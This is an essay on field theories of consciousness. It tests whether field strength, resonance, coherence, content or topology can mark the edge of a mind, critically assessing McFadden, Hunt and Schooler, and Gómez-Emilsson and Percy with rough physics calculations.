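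Suppose a theorist says that the mind ends where the field drops below 0.66 millivolts per metre, which puts its edge 2 centimetres ahead of the patch. Halving the threshold moves the edge only 26% further out, to about 2.5 centimetres, but it doubles the volume inside the edge and, if cells are evenly packed, the number of cells too. With a threshold a thousand times lower than the first, the edge is 20 centimetres away, well outside the head. Nothing special happens to the field at any of these distances, so the theorist has no physical reason to prefer one threshold to another.

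Jones and Hunt describe the field as weakening exponentially. An exponential decline has a characteristic length, the distance over which the strength halves, which a theorist could use to set a mind's edge. The fields of fine patterns in a sheet of cells do fade exponentially, but the halving distance depends on how fine the pattern is, so each pattern would have its own edge. The overall field of a small patch weakens with the cube of the distance, so it has no characteristic length.

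The strength of an electric field also depends on how the observer is moving. In the frame of reference of someone walking through the garden at 1.4 metres per second, the Earth's magnetic field adds an electric field of up to about 0.07 millivolts per metre everywhere, including inside the woman's head. The edge at 0.66 millivolts per metre could therefore be three-quarters of a millimetre further out for the walker than for the man on the bench. A theorist could sensibly use the strength measured by an observer at rest relative to the brain, but doing so assumes we already know which object the mind belongs to.

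Real heads are not uniform conductors, since the skull conducts poorly and almost no current flows into the air. But currents inside the head leave charge on the scalp, which produces an electric field in the surrounding air. The magnetic field passes through the skull almost unchanged. These complications change the calculated values, but the field still weakens with distance and has no outer edge.

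### Shielding by the fluid in the head

McFadden argued in 2006 that the fluid around the brain acts as a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that keeps out electric fields. Ions in the fluid move until their own field almost cancels the one from outside. He cites an estimate that a field of 1,000 volts per metre alternating 60 times a second, typical of a power line, produces only 0.00004 volts per metre inside the head, a 25-million-fold reduction. If the man's brain produced a field of 0.1 millivolts per metre in the air beside the woman's head, the same reduction would leave about four trillionths of a volt per metre inside it. McFadden regards even the field that the power line produces inside the head as much weaker than the random electrical noise in cell membranes.

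McFadden used the idea of a cage to explain why power lines and mobile phones do not disturb our thoughts, and it works well for electric fields. It is less useful for finding the edge of a mind. He acknowledges that magnetic fields enter tissue much more readily than electric fields, and that changing magnetic fields induce currents in the brain. Doctors use this effect to stimulate the brain with a magnetic coil held against the scalp. The man's brain also produces a changing magnetic field, but it does not disturb the woman's brain because it is very weak, not because a cage keeps it out.

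The fluid does not contain the brain's own field, either. McFadden points out that EEG would be impossible if the field of synchronised cells did not reach the scalp. Two people are shielded from each other partly by the air between them, because an electric field in air can drive hardly any current through a head. If two brains lay side by side in the same salty fluid, currents from each would flow through the other.

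Gómez-Emilsson and Percy conclude that on McFadden's account two neighbouring brains should become a single mind if someone safely removed the fluid or otherwise connected their fields. McFadden could accept this, in which case minds would be private only because anatomy happens to keep their fields apart. But someone could connect the fields gradually, starting with the faintest leakage of current, and we can't tell from shielding how strong the connection would have to be before two minds became one.

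McFadden also explains privacy more generally, in a way that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe as metaphysical. He holds that information in a field is an experience from the inside, while people outside can read it but not feel it. This would explain why a neurologist who studies the woman's EEG does not get a backache. But it presupposes that the field has an inside and an outside, and a theory of boundaries is supposed to explain where one ends and the other begins.

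### Only strong fields near active cells

Jones avoids much of the overlap by denying that weak fields unite anything. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report that Jones located minds like ours only in strong, highly localised fields around ion currents. In a later article, he and Hunt apply the same idea within the brain, saying that activity remains subliminal where the field is too weak to unify consciousness fully. This position is consistent, and it may explain why people are unaware of much of what their brains do.

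But if weak fields separate two people, they should also separate parts of one person. Suppose the woman's backache and the sound of the bell each depend on a patch of cortex like the one in the calculation. The patches are 6 centimetres apart, and both dipoles point the same way along the line between them. Halfway between the patches, each contributes about 0.20 millivolts per metre, for a total of 0.39.

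If the threshold is 0.66 millivolts per metre, there are two strong regions with a gap between them, so the backache and the bell belong to different minds. If the threshold is 0.33, the regions join and there is one mind, although nothing about the woman is different. If the right threshold is very close to 0.39, a slight change in the activity of either patch could divide her mind or reunite it.

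Jones could answer that nerve fibres cross the gap between distant regions, and that ion currents keep the field strong close to the fibres. But then the extent of the mind depends on the fibres, which continue beyond the brain. Similar currents flow in those that run from the woman's back to her spinal cord. Jones already extends the mind beyond the brain by including the retina in the conscious image, so he needs some reason to exclude the nerves in her back. McFadden rejected connections between cells as the basis of unity because such connections extend throughout the body.

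Strong fields also occur in other organs. The heart's signal is about a millivolt at the chest, compared with tens of microvolts for the brain's signal at the scalp, and it often interferes with EEG recordings. As a panpsychist, Jones can accept that the heart has some experience of its own. He also holds that a conscious field must influence what the body does, which might explain why the woman talks about what happens in her brain and not in her heart, but that explanation depends on what the field affects rather than how strong it is.

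Gómez-Emilsson and Percy similarly argue that Jones may have explained why unity does not extend beyond a person, but not why there is only one subject inside a person. A brain must contain many places where a boundary could enclose a strong enough field, and Jones does not say which of them marks the edge of the experience the woman reports. *The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* usefully separates the question of what minimum condition any experience must meet from the question of where an experience ends. A minimum field strength could be a reasonable answer to the first question and still leave the boundary unexplained.

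### Fading into noise

A threshold set by nature, like the freezing point of water, would be less arbitrary. Neural noise might provide one. According to Ward and Guevara, the activity of unsynchronised networks of nerve cells is indistinguishable from this noise more than a few centimetres away. They infer that only highly synchronised groups contribute to an integrated field.

That limit applies to unsynchronised cells, but Ward and Guevara think consciousness depends on synchronised ones, whose fields reach further. If 10,000 equal cells produce a field 100 times stronger when synchronised, the field falls to any given level about 4.6 times further away. So if the unsynchronised field disappeared into noise at 3 centimetres, the synchronised field would disappear at about 14 centimetres. Ward and Guevara locate the conscious field in the thalamus, which is closer to the scalp than that.

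Whether noise hides a signal also depends on how long someone records. EEG researchers often recover responses too weak to see in a single recording by averaging many repetitions, and averaging 100 reduces random noise tenfold. If the edge were the distance at which a researcher could just detect the dipole's field, this averaging would more than double that distance without any change in the brain.

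A theorist could say instead that the mind extends as far as its field can affect the firing of nerve cells. This is a better proposal because it connects the mind's edge to something that affects behaviour. But nerve cells vary greatly in their sensitivity. McFadden cites experiments in which fields of 10 to 20 volts per metre altered firing in brain tissue from turtles and guinea pigs. He also cites one in which a mollusc's nerve cell responded to a magnetic field about as strong as the Earth's, associated with an electric field of only 0.00026 volts per metre.

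For the dipole in the calculation, a threshold of 10 volts per metre would put the edge less than a millimetre away, and a threshold of 0.00026 volts per metre would put it 2.7 centimetres away. McFadden holds that weak fields mostly affect cells that are already close to firing. The edge would then differ even between cells of the same type, and would shift as each cell became more or less ready to fire.

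Noise doesn't isolate one region within the brain, either, because fields mix throughout it. Ward and Guevara say they need a process that eliminates or cancels local fields in favour of a final one, to keep the fields of unconscious processing in the cortex out of the conscious field. Adding fields together doesn't selectively cancel the unconscious contributions and leave the conscious ones. Two contributions that are equal and opposite at one point cancel there, but generally not elsewhere.

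### Which boundary problems these replies solve

The table applies the three replies to the five boundary problems that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy distinguish. "In practice" means that the fields involved are present but too weak to matter.

| Problem | Shielding | Strong local fields | Fading into noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard edge** | Unsolved. The fluid weakens outside fields without removing them. | Unsolved. Someone has to choose how strong is strong enough. | Unsolved. The limit depends on the receiver and on how long it averages. |
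| **Lower levels** | Not addressed. | Unsolved. One brain contains many strong regions. | Unsolved. Fields mix throughout the brain. |
| **Higher levels** | Solved in practice while air separates people's heads. | Solved in practice. | Solved in practice at ordinary distances. |
| **Privacy** | Solved in practice for electric fields, but not for magnetic ones. | Solved in practice. | Solved in practice at ordinary distances. |
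| **Time** | Not addressed. | Unsolved. The strength of a field rises and falls many times a second. | Not addressed. |

The successes in the table are real. Singers in a choir may keep excellent time, but the field from one singer's brain is extremely weak inside another's. A field theorist can therefore explain why the choir has no mind of its own, if weak fields do not unite anything. But that assumption creates difficulties within a single brain, where fields also weaken over a few centimetres.

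Field strength is also a poor guide to how an experience continues through time. If a patch's field oscillates 40 times a second, it passes through zero 80 times a second. An edge that depended on the strength at each instant would repeatedly shrink to nothing and regrow. Averaging the strength over time would prevent this, but the edge would then depend on the averaging period the theorist chose.

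### If edges only seem sharp

Field theorists could stop looking for a mind's exact edge. Clouds and mountains are real although nobody can say exactly where they end, and perhaps minds are the same. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think some field theorists hold a view like this, in which the field weakens so steeply that its boundary seems sharp to the person inside it.

Accepting fuzzy edges is the most natural position for someone who wants to rely on decay, and it makes the arbitrary threshold less of a problem. We can count two mountains without drawing a line between them, but in less clear cases we have to decide how deep the dip between two summits must be. One list of British hills requires a drop of 150 metres on all sides. This rule is harmless because nothing about a hill depends on whether it is on the list. It is harder to believe that the number of people in pain could depend on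 such a convention, so a theorist who accepts fuzzy edges may also have to accept that there is sometimes no definite number of minds.

A related reply is that reality is continuous and the sharp edge is an illusion, because the brain presents its experience as firmly bounded. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy respond that a defender of this view would have to explain how the brain does this and why evolution favoured it. They add that an illusion of unity is itself an experience that combines several pieces of information, so it would indirectly reintroduce the hard boundary.

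An illusion of unity still requires some unity, but that does not imply a hard boundary. A photograph can show a sharp line even if the edges of the paper are frayed. Similarly, an experience could seem to have a sharp edge without having one.

The fuzzy view faces a more serious problem if field strength determines how far sensations belong together, because belonging then comes in degrees. In the uniform conductor of the calculation, a patch 50 centimetres away contributes about 16,000 times less to the field than one 2 centimetres away. If the man sits 50 centimetres from the woman, his toothache would belong to her experience very slightly. This cannot just mean that she feels it faintly, because a faint pain is fully part of the experience of whoever has it. The theorist would have to explain what it means for a pain to be only partly hers, and how that differs from its not being hers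 at all.

The same rule would apply within her brain. The cells that respond to her back are close to those that respond to her hip, while many of the cells that respond to the chair are several centimetres further away, at the back of her head. If unity weakened with the field, her backache should be more closely united with an itch on her hip than with the sight of the chair. People do not report this. An itch and a pain may feel more alike than a pain and a colour, but the woman experiences all three together, and none seems only partly there.

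## Can resonance, coherence or content mark the edge of a mind?

Some theorists look for the edge of a mind in what the field does rather than how strong it is. They ask whether its parts share a rhythm or whether it carries a certain kind of information. Such an edge might be as natural as the edge of ice on a pond, but a pond can have several separate sheets of ice. So a theorist has to show that the criterion is all-or-nothing and that it picks out only one region in the woman's head.

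### The slowest shared rhythm

The most detailed proposal based on rhythm is general resonance theory, developed by the philosopher Tam Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler. *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (2019) starts from panpsychism and adds that everything oscillates. In their theory, when neighbouring things settle into a common rhythm, more information passes between them, and faster, and their small experiences combine into a larger one. They think that in brains this involves a shift from signalling between cells to much faster exchange through electromagnetic fields.

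How far the larger experience extends depends on the speed and frequency of the shared rhythm. Closer To Truth's *Hunt and Schooler’s General Resonance Theory*, a summary that Hunt checked, credits him with a formula for this in 2020:

x = v/f

- x is the extent of the conscious thing, in metres.
- v is the speed of the waves that carry the rhythm, in metres per second.
- f is the frequency of the slowest rhythm that all the parts share, in cycles per second.

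So x is the wavelength, the distance a wave travels in one cycle. The theta rhythm has about 5 cycles per second, and Hunt and Schooler give its waves a speed of 3 metres per second across the brain, so x is 0.6 metres. For the beta rhythm, at 25 cycles per second and 0.23 metres per second, x is about 9 millimetres.

A brain is less than 20 centimetres long, so 0.6 metres would extend the woman's mind well into her neighbour's head when he leans against her. Theta waves do not reach his head because they need nerve tissue to travel through, but in that case the tissue sets the edge rather than the formula. The result also depends heavily on the speed used. *Cycles upon Cycles* (2025), a preprint on the theory that has not been peer reviewed, uses 47 kilometres per second for electromagnetic fields in brain tissue. At that speed, the formula gives 9,400 metres for theta. The preprint concludes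 that theta is more than adequate for integrating a whole brain, which is true, but the same distance would also take in the brains of everyone nearby.

A fairer reading is that x is an upper limit, since Hunt and Schooler describe speed and frequency as limiting factors. Places further apart than x cannot share the rhythm, while closer places may or may not. On this reading, the edge of the mind is wherever places stop sharing the rhythm.

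Sharing can stop sharply. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens noticed that pendulum clocks on a common support fall into step. In a simple model, φ is the angle by which one pendulum leads the other, Δ is the rate at which that lead would grow if the clocks were apart, and K is the greatest rate at which the support can correct it:

dφ/dt = Δ − K sin φ

If K is at least as large as Δ, the lead settles at a fixed value and the clocks keep the same time. If K is smaller, the lead keeps growing. This is a natural threshold, which field strength lacks. Hunt and Schooler assume a similar threshold, saying that things share a rhythm once their coupling reaches a critical value.

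Nerve cells are much noisier than clocks. Near the threshold, two groups of cells will lock for a while, slip, and lock again, so someone has to decide how much slipping one mind can have. In *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, Gómez-Emilsson credits Hunt with finding what binds experiences together but thinks Hunt didn't explain what sets their boundary, because networks of oscillators have "observer-imposed boundaries". Observers in relative motion may also disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, which is a difficulty for any theory that relies on synchrony.

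Young, Hunt and Ericson (2022), in *The Slowest Shared Resonance*, looked for support in the rest of the body, predicting that organs further from the brain would share slower rhythms with it. The eyes, about 5 centimetres away, share a rhythm of 3 to 4 cycles per second. The heart, at 30 centimetres, shares one of 0.1, and the stomach, at 50 centimetres, one of 0.05. The order matches the prediction, but it rests on very few organs, and they found no such rhythm for the spinal cord. The stomach's rhythm also comes from pacemaker cells in its own wall, so distance may have nothing to do with its slowness. The numbers also fit the formula only as a limit. For x to equal the actual distances, signals from the stomach would have to be at least six times slower than those from the eyes, but Young and colleagues say that lower frequencies travel faster.

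### Choirs and dancers

In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that Hunt has to address the rhythms people share when they sing in choirs or dance together, which are slower than most of the brain's. Suppose the singers in a choir all breathe once every four seconds. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so if sound carries the rhythm, x is 1,360 metres, which would easily put the whole choir inside one mind.

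Some resonance theorists welcome this. In *From Micro to Macro*, Young, Robbins and Shelat (2022) propose that the slowest rhythm a group shares marks the boundary of a possible group mind. They describe a performance by a dancer whose very slow movements followed her breathing. The more attentive the audience was, the more closely people's breathing matched. They also cite findings that groups with synchronised brain rhythms cooperate better and feel closer to one another.

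They say, however, that it is far too early to conclude that groups are conscious, and that nobody knows how much synchrony would be enough. In their view, each singer would also keep her own mind and have no access to the others' experiences. They think true synchrony requires people to adjust to one another, which would exclude two strangers listening to the same song in different cities.

But all the evidence they cite is of effects on the members. Singers who breathe together may feel close just because coordinating has become easy. Young and colleagues suggest asking pairs of strangers and couples to breathe in step and then report how merged they feel. A positive result would show how two people feel, but it would be just as likely if there were no third mind.

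Hunt could exclude choirs by requiring the shift from cell signals to fields, because singers influence each other through sound and sight, and hardly at all through their brains' fields. This would be a principled reason, but it is not available to Young and colleagues, who think shared rhythms picked up through the senses can replace nerve fibres "to identical effect". If sound can join parts into one mind, the shared rhythm is sufficient and the electromagnetic field is optional.

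### Minds inside minds

On Hunt's theory, small minds survive when they join a larger one. He and Schooler borrow a line from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, "the many become one and are increased by one". They contrast this with integrated information theory, which allows only the most integrated of several overlapping systems to be conscious. Closer To Truth's *Schooler’s General Resonance Theory and Subjective Time* describes a version in which lower levels of a single brain may have limited experiences of their own.

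So the rule is meant to allow more than one region per brain. A theta rhythm across the woman's cortex would mark one mind, and patches of faster gamma rhythm within it would mark others. Hunt and Schooler call the mind she reports the dominant one, and *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* explains that, on their theory, synchrony unifies it. But synchrony can't also explain why that mind dominates, because if the widest shared rhythm dominated, the choir's mind would dominate the singer's.

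A resonance theorist could say instead that experiences occur at every level, and that we hear only about the one that controls the woman's speech. This view is consistent and explains her reports. However, it picks out her mind by what that mind controls, and a functionalist could do the same without mentioning resonance.

A further question, raised in Conscious Entities' *Good vibrations?* (2018), is how resonance could produce a structured experience if it makes all the neurons do the same thing at once. Hunt and Schooler can answer that the content depends on which neurons take part, and fast rhythms can differ from place to place within a slow one. This seems right, but it means the parts of an experience share only some of their rhythms, and the theorist has to say which ones count.

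### A transition in the zero-point field

According to quantum theory, an electromagnetic field fluctuates slightly even in a dark, empty box, at the lowest energy possible. Physicists call this lowest-energy state the zero-point field. The field can oscillate in many patterns, or modes, each with its own frequency, just as a guitar string can vibrate at its basic note and at several higher ones.

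Joachim Keppler and the philosopher Itay Shani think this field is the raw material of consciousness throughout the universe, so they have to explain how separate minds form within a single field. Normally the field's modes fluctuate independently. But when the molecules of a brain interact strongly enough with certain modes, those modes lock together and oscillate in step, while the rest keep fluctuating independently. The locked state is an attractor: the system settles into it and returns to it after a small disturbance.

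Keppler's model for this is superradiance. A thousand excited atoms emitting light in step can briefly shine nearly a million times as brightly as one atom, compared with a thousand times if they emit independently, because their waves add up as the fields of synchronised nerve cells do. A small change in conditions can therefore produce very different behaviour.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy quote Shani and Keppler as offering a "clear demarcation criterion" for conscious systems, although Shani and Keppler also think that atoms probably have a rudimentary consciousness. These claims are compatible because experience could vary in richness even if the locking that unites it is all-or-nothing, just as ice can vary in thickness and still have an edge. A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, but with enough molecules the blur might be too small to matter.

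Locking has more trouble explaining the number of minds, because it selects modes, and a mode is a pattern of oscillation, not a place. The woman and her neighbour have the same kinds of molecules in their brains, so they should lock onto the same frequencies, as two guitars in different rooms can play the same note. Their minds are presumably separate because the molecules are in different heads. Within one head, several patches could lock separately, so the theory would also have to explain why the patches for the backache and the bell form a single locked state.

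Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think the idea is worth pursuing but say that nobody has fully explained how it would produce a hard boundary. The zero-point field is at least essential to Shani and Keppler's view, because they think minds are disturbances in it. But their view assumes that the field is a kind of consciousness, and the field's known physical effects give no sign of this.

### Coherence comes in degrees

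Eric Bond's theory relies on coherence. Two waves are coherent when the offset between their peaks stays constant. Laser light is highly coherent, unlike light from a bulb. According to Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, Bond's basic units of experience are coherent fields at the scale of atoms, and light waves integrate these fields. In part of his account, experience fades with distance, but they suggest that he could put a sharp boundary where coherence breaks down.

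Coherence usually breaks down gradually. One can measure it by drawing the lead at each moment as an arrow of length 1 pointing at that angle, and averaging the arrows. The average has length 1 if the lead never changes, about 0.71 if it spends half the time at 0 degrees and half at 90, and 0 if it spends equal time at every angle.

Suppose the coherence between the activity for the chair and that for the bell is 0.71, and the coherence between the activity for the bell and that for the backache is the same. If the two leads vary independently, the coherence between the chair and the backache is only 0.5. A theorist who requires at least 0.6 would have to say that the woman experiences the chair with the bell and the bell with the backache, but not the chair with the backache. Gómez-Emilsson thinks such an overlap is impossible.

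Bond could count everything linked by a chain of coherent neighbours as one mind, which would remove the overlap. He would still have to choose a threshold for coherence between neighbours, and a single weak link could join two minds or divide one. Hunt faces the same difficulty whenever rhythms are only partly synchronised.

### A robot with a model of itself

Ward and Guevara's criterion is what the field represents. As Gómez-Emilsson and Percy explain their view, a field has a first-person perspective if it expresses a model of an environment, of a self, and of the actions that self can take. The fields of unconscious processing do not express such a model, although they can supply information to a field that does. This view fits the woman in the garden well, because she experiences a chair at a distance from her, a back that is hers, and the possibility of getting up.

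Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer with the example of a robot that has a camera, a mechanical hand and AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The camera captures the board, and the program evaluates the moves the hand can make. In a minimal way, the robot has a world, a self and a set of possible actions, and its circuits inevitably produce an electromagnetic field.

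Ward and Guevara claim that a field contains all the information in its sources, so the model should be in the robot's field and not only in its program. They could consistently accept that the robot has a very simple experience. Or they could require a richer model, but they would then need a threshold, because models range from a thermostat's to a person's without an obvious gap.

Content is also a poor guide to where an experience ends. If one page of a book has a map on it, the whole book contains the map. Similarly, if a region of the woman's thalamus expresses a model of her in the garden, so does a larger region that includes her neighbour's head. Choosing the smallest region that expresses the model would avoid this, but a slightly smaller region would usually express a slightly poorer model. Brains also have more than one model of the body. The cerebellum helps to predict the results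 of movements, yet people can remain conscious without it. Ward and Guevara's evidence for choosing the thalamus fits a theory based on nerve cells equally well.

### Enough complexity for a mind

McFadden has suggested a more general requirement. In a 2020 passage that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy quote, he says a field must at least have "sufficient complexity" to qualify as conscious, and so he excludes the field of a toaster. This is a sensible minimum, since an experience of a garden needs a field with many distinguishable states.

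He does not say how much complexity is enough, and complexity seems to be a matter of degree. One common measure is the length of the shortest complete description. By that measure, the woman's field together with her neighbour's is more complex than hers alone, so choosing the most complex region would mean including the garden and eventually the universe. Choosing the region with the most complexity per cubic millimetre would instead select a patch of tissue too small to hold the whole scene.

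McFadden can combine complexity with his other requirement, that conscious information must be able to affect speech, action or memory. The combination is much better at finding one mind per person, because the woman has one mouth and her neighbour's toothache does not reach the cells that move it. But nerve fibres also carry information to those cells, and do so more selectively than a field. If the backache is hers because information about it reaches those cells, it should not matter whether a field or nerve fibres carried it.

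## Can the topology of the field mark the edge of a mind?

Strength, coherence and complexity come in degrees, so a theorist who uses one of them to mark the edge of a mind has to say how much is enough. A loop of string, by contrast, is either closed or not, and stretching or bending a closed loop doesn't open it unless the string breaks. Topology studies properties of this kind. In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the layout of the brain's electromagnetic field closes off some regions from their surroundings, and that each of these topological pockets is one experience.

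### Pockets and memory

A field line is a curve that follows the direction of a field. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that magnetic field lines almost always form closed loops and that electric ones sometimes do. They argue that a closed structure, while it lasts, can stop energy in the same range of frequencies from entering or leaving the region inside it, though X-rays or sound could still pass through. They compare this to twisting a balloon until it pinches shut.

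They imagine a pocket several centimetres across that lasts a few milliseconds before the brain's activity changes and another forms. The table gives their answers to the five boundary problems.

| Problem | Their answer |
|---|---|
| **Hard edge** | The edge of the experience is the edge of the pocket. Everything inside is unified because fields are unified by nature. |
| **Lower levels** | Smaller pockets have their own experiences, usually simple and very brief. Only the pocket that contains the activity of the brain's immediate memory has an experience that seems to last. |
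| **Higher levels** | Any larger pockets have their own experiences too, and memory again picks out the one at the scale of a person. |
| **Privacy** | Two pockets might merge in principle, but bringing two brains close enough would probably destroy the structures that make the pockets. The result would be a new subject. |
| **Time** | A pocket has some duration of its own. Successive pockets draw on the same memory, so experience seems continuous. |

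If each pocket lasts five milliseconds, a bell that rings for two seconds spans 400 pockets, and each is strictly a new subject. The woman in the garden hears one long note because every pocket includes what her brain retains from the moments before.

Rosenberg worried that a theory with so many subjects would be "panpsychism run wild". Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that a human body has about 30 trillion cells, and that we have got used to such numbers. This is a fair answer, but they also have to explain why only one pocket seems to be the woman. They say a piece of electromagnetic activity can be inside only one closed pocket at a time, so only one pocket can contain her immediate memory.

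That rule fails if pockets can be inside other pockets. Their paper allows for subjects nested within us and beyond us. In later conference slides, *Electromagnetic Field Topology as a Solution to the Boundary Problem of Consciousness* (2024), Gómez Emilsson and Percy accept that perfect nesting may be possible and leave it for discussion. If perfect nesting is possible, a larger pocket would also contain her memory, and two subjects would each believe they were her.

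Memory could link successive states of nerve cells as easily as successive pockets. Topology's contribution to this theory is the sharp edge, so the theory depends on whether the brain's field has one.

### An edge that is the same for everyone and has effects

According to special relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two events in different places happen at the same time. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that if binding required activity in different places to be exactly simultaneous, the woman's experience would be unified for someone sitting beside her but not for someone walking past. Parts of her brain also move at slightly different speeds, so her experience might not be unified even for her.

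*The View From My Topological Pocket*, a 2023 Qualia Computing essay by Gómez-Emilsson, argues that a frame of reference doesn't unify the measurements made from it. A person could use a banana as a frame of reference, recording when signals reach different parts of it and working out where everything else is, but the person would be bringing those measurements together, not the banana. He thinks a brain is in the same position if it consists only of particles and forces. The unity would have to come from something absolute, and he suggests the topology of the field.

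The disagreement about simultaneity is extremely small at everyday speeds. For two events a distance L apart along the direction of motion, it is

Δt = vL/c²

- v is the relative speed of the observers, here a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second.
- L is the distance between the events, here 15 centimetres.
- c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second.

The result is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, hundreds of trillions of times shorter than a nerve impulse, which lasts about a thousandth of a second. The argument therefore refutes a theory that requires exact synchrony, but hardly affects one that allows cells to be a millisecond apart. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept this but ask what determines how much inexactness is allowed.

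A commenter on Gómez-Emilsson's 2026 essay suggested a simpler answer, that all observers should use the rest frame of the subject's brain. The commenter added that nobody has examined their own experience from several frames, so introspection can't show that experience is frame-invariant. This is a good reply, but the theory would still need another way to specify which brain, or which part of it, defines the frame.

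There is a stronger case for requiring the edge to have effects. If the edges of experiences had none, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy say, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that evolution had given them to us. They think a pocket could influence its parts without breaking any physical law, as a traffic jam does. A jam consists entirely of cars responding to nearby cars, yet it limits how fast each of them can go. They expect this influence to be small, perhaps tipping a decision when the brain is almost evenly balanced between two outcomes.

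The experiments on fields and firing make a small influence plausible. They show that cells respond to the field around them, but they don't show that a cell is affected by whether a field line closes somewhere else.

### The 2026 version

Gómez-Emilsson revised the theory in *How Mind Dust Becomes More Than Mind Dust*, which he calls a "Hail Mary effort" and wrote with heavy help from the AI model Claude. Pockets now get their edges from defects, which are places where a field has no single direction, such as the whorl of hair on the crown of a head. Combing can move the whorl but can't smooth it away. If you follow a small circle around it, the direction of the hair makes one full turn. The number of turns, called the winding number, is always a whole number, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

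He says that in a flat field whose arrows mostly point the same way, a vortex and an anti-vortex, whose arrows turn in the opposite sense, force the lines around them to enclose a region. If the two meet and cancel, the region disappears. He considered whether experience might be located at one of these defects but rejected the idea. In his view, the defects only mark the edge, and the experience fills the space inside.

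He also rejects using level sets, the surfaces where some quantity has a particular value, as edges. One example is the surface where the electric potential is zero. Only differences in potential have physical effects, and EEG technicians choose which electrode to call zero. If they choose another, the zero surface moves although nothing in the head has changed. Rejecting level sets narrows the original proposal, which mentioned surfaces of equal potential as well as field lines.

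The new pockets are four-dimensional: each is a region of both space and time. The 2023 paper already described pockets this way, but the new account uses their duration to explain more. Gómez-Emilsson admits that points inside a pocket still respond only to their neighbours, and he hopes to overcome this by treating the whole region as the basic unit and its separate instants as artificial divisions. If a pocket lasts some tens of milliseconds, signals have time to cross it, and every part can affect every other. David Pearce prefers a duration of femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. Gómez-Emilsson disagrees but leaves the figure for experiments to settle.

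Allowing that much time weakens the case for a field. A nerve signal at 10 metres per second crosses 15 centimetres in 15 milliseconds, so nerve cells can also affect one another within that time. A theorist could treat their activity, too, as a region of space and time that isn't divided into instants.

Gómez-Emilsson suggests that the mathematics of a pocket might resemble a sum over histories, a method in quantum physics that predicts a result by adding up contributions from every way it could come about. He claims only that this method treats a region as a whole more naturally than a series of snapshots does, not that it explains consciousness. However, for a field with local laws, a sum over histories gives the same predictions as the usual equations, so it does not add any influence between points.

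The revision also creates a problem about memory. Consecutive pockets did not overlap in the 2024 slides, but in the 2026 version they overlap in time, and the overlap carries information from one to the next. Suppose the woman's backache is in one pocket, the sound of the bell is in the overlap, and a thought about lunch is in the next pocket. The backache shares an experience with the bell, and so does the thought. By Gómez-Emilsson's own argument for sharp edges, the backache and the thought must also be in the same experience. If every pocket overlaps the next, the same reasoning makes a whole waking day one experience.

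He claims that nobody could slice a pocket into two copies, which would avoid the slicing problem. That may be true of some pockets, but sliding a sheet horizontally through a tall whirlpool leaves one whirlpool above the sheet and another below.

Gómez-Emilsson concedes that a continuous field doesn't completely solve the boundary problem, because someone still has to specify which field and which part of it counts. He thinks a complete solution needs a system whose own activity determines its units. In a companion post, *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind* (2026), he contrasts such systems with programs like Conway's Game of Life, where a fixed grid of cells follows fixed rules and the moving shapes are patterns that people pick out. He says it is an open question whether the brain is the right kind of system. One reader of the companion post objected that it skips many steps between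 topology and minds.

### Closed loops in the brain's field

Whether the brain's field could contain pockets is partly a textbook physics question. The calculations below are rough and do not come from Gómez-Emilsson or Percy.

In the quasi-static approximation, electric field lines in brain tissue do not form closed loops. An electric field points from higher potential to lower, so the potential keeps falling along a line and the line can't return to its starting point. A changing magnetic field can drive electric lines into loops, as it does in a transformer, but the brain's magnetic field is very weak. If it were one picotesla (a trillionth of a tesla) and oscillated 40 times a second, it would produce an electric field of about six trillionths of a volt per metre around a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres. The small patch of cortex in the earlier calculation produces more than ten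 million times that at a distance of 4 centimetres, so an electric loop could exist only where the rest of the field had almost vanished.

Magnetic field lines have no ends, which makes them more promising. But a closed line is only a curve, so it doesn't divide the space around it into an inside and an outside. Lines can also wind around until they cover a doughnut-shaped surface, as they do in some fusion reactors. Even such a surface doesn't keep other fields out, because fields add. If two people lean their heads together, the field from one brain adds to the field inside such a surface in the other exactly as it would if the surface weren't there.

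The Earth's magnetic field is a bigger obstacle. It is about 50 microtesla, while the brain's is about a picotesla or less outside the head, so the Earth's is at least 50 million times stronger. The brain's field is stronger close to active cells. A thousandth of a millimetre from a nerve fibre carrying 10 nanoamperes, it is about 2 nanotesla, still 25,000 times weaker than the Earth's.

Above the scale of molecules, the total magnetic field in the woman's brain therefore points in almost exactly the same direction as the Earth's field. A picotesla field shifts a field line sideways by only about three millionths of a millimetre over 15 centimetres. Each line keeps advancing in the direction of the Earth's field, so it can't form a closed loop inside her head. The lines enter one side of her head and leave the other, and some may then pass through the man's.

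A defender of pockets could count only the brain's own contribution to the field, but this again assumes that we know which sources belong to the mind. The requirement that energy be in the same frequency range suggests counting only fields that change as fast as brain activity does. This excludes the Earth's field, which is almost steady, but not the field of household wiring, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second and is often tens of thousands of times stronger than the brain's.

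MRI scanners give some evidence about the total field. A typical scanner applies 3 tesla, 60,000 times the Earth's field. People inside sometimes feel dizzy, but they stay conscious and don't report that their experience has lost its boundary. So if a mind has a magnetic boundary, that boundary can't depend on the total pattern of magnetic field lines.

### Knotted light and solar storms

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy support their idea with research on knotted fields. The physicist Antonio Rañada described such fields mathematically in 1989, and William Irvine and Dirk Bouwmeester later investigated how light might take this form. In the simplest case, every field line is a closed loop, and any two loops are linked like rings in a chain.

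These are solutions of Maxwell's equations for empty space, without charges or currents, and they describe waves that move at the speed of light. Light crosses 15 centimetres in half a billionth of a second. A pocket that lasts five milliseconds would have to stay in place ten million times longer than that. The brain's field also can't sustain a knot by itself, because it depends at each moment on the cells' currents.

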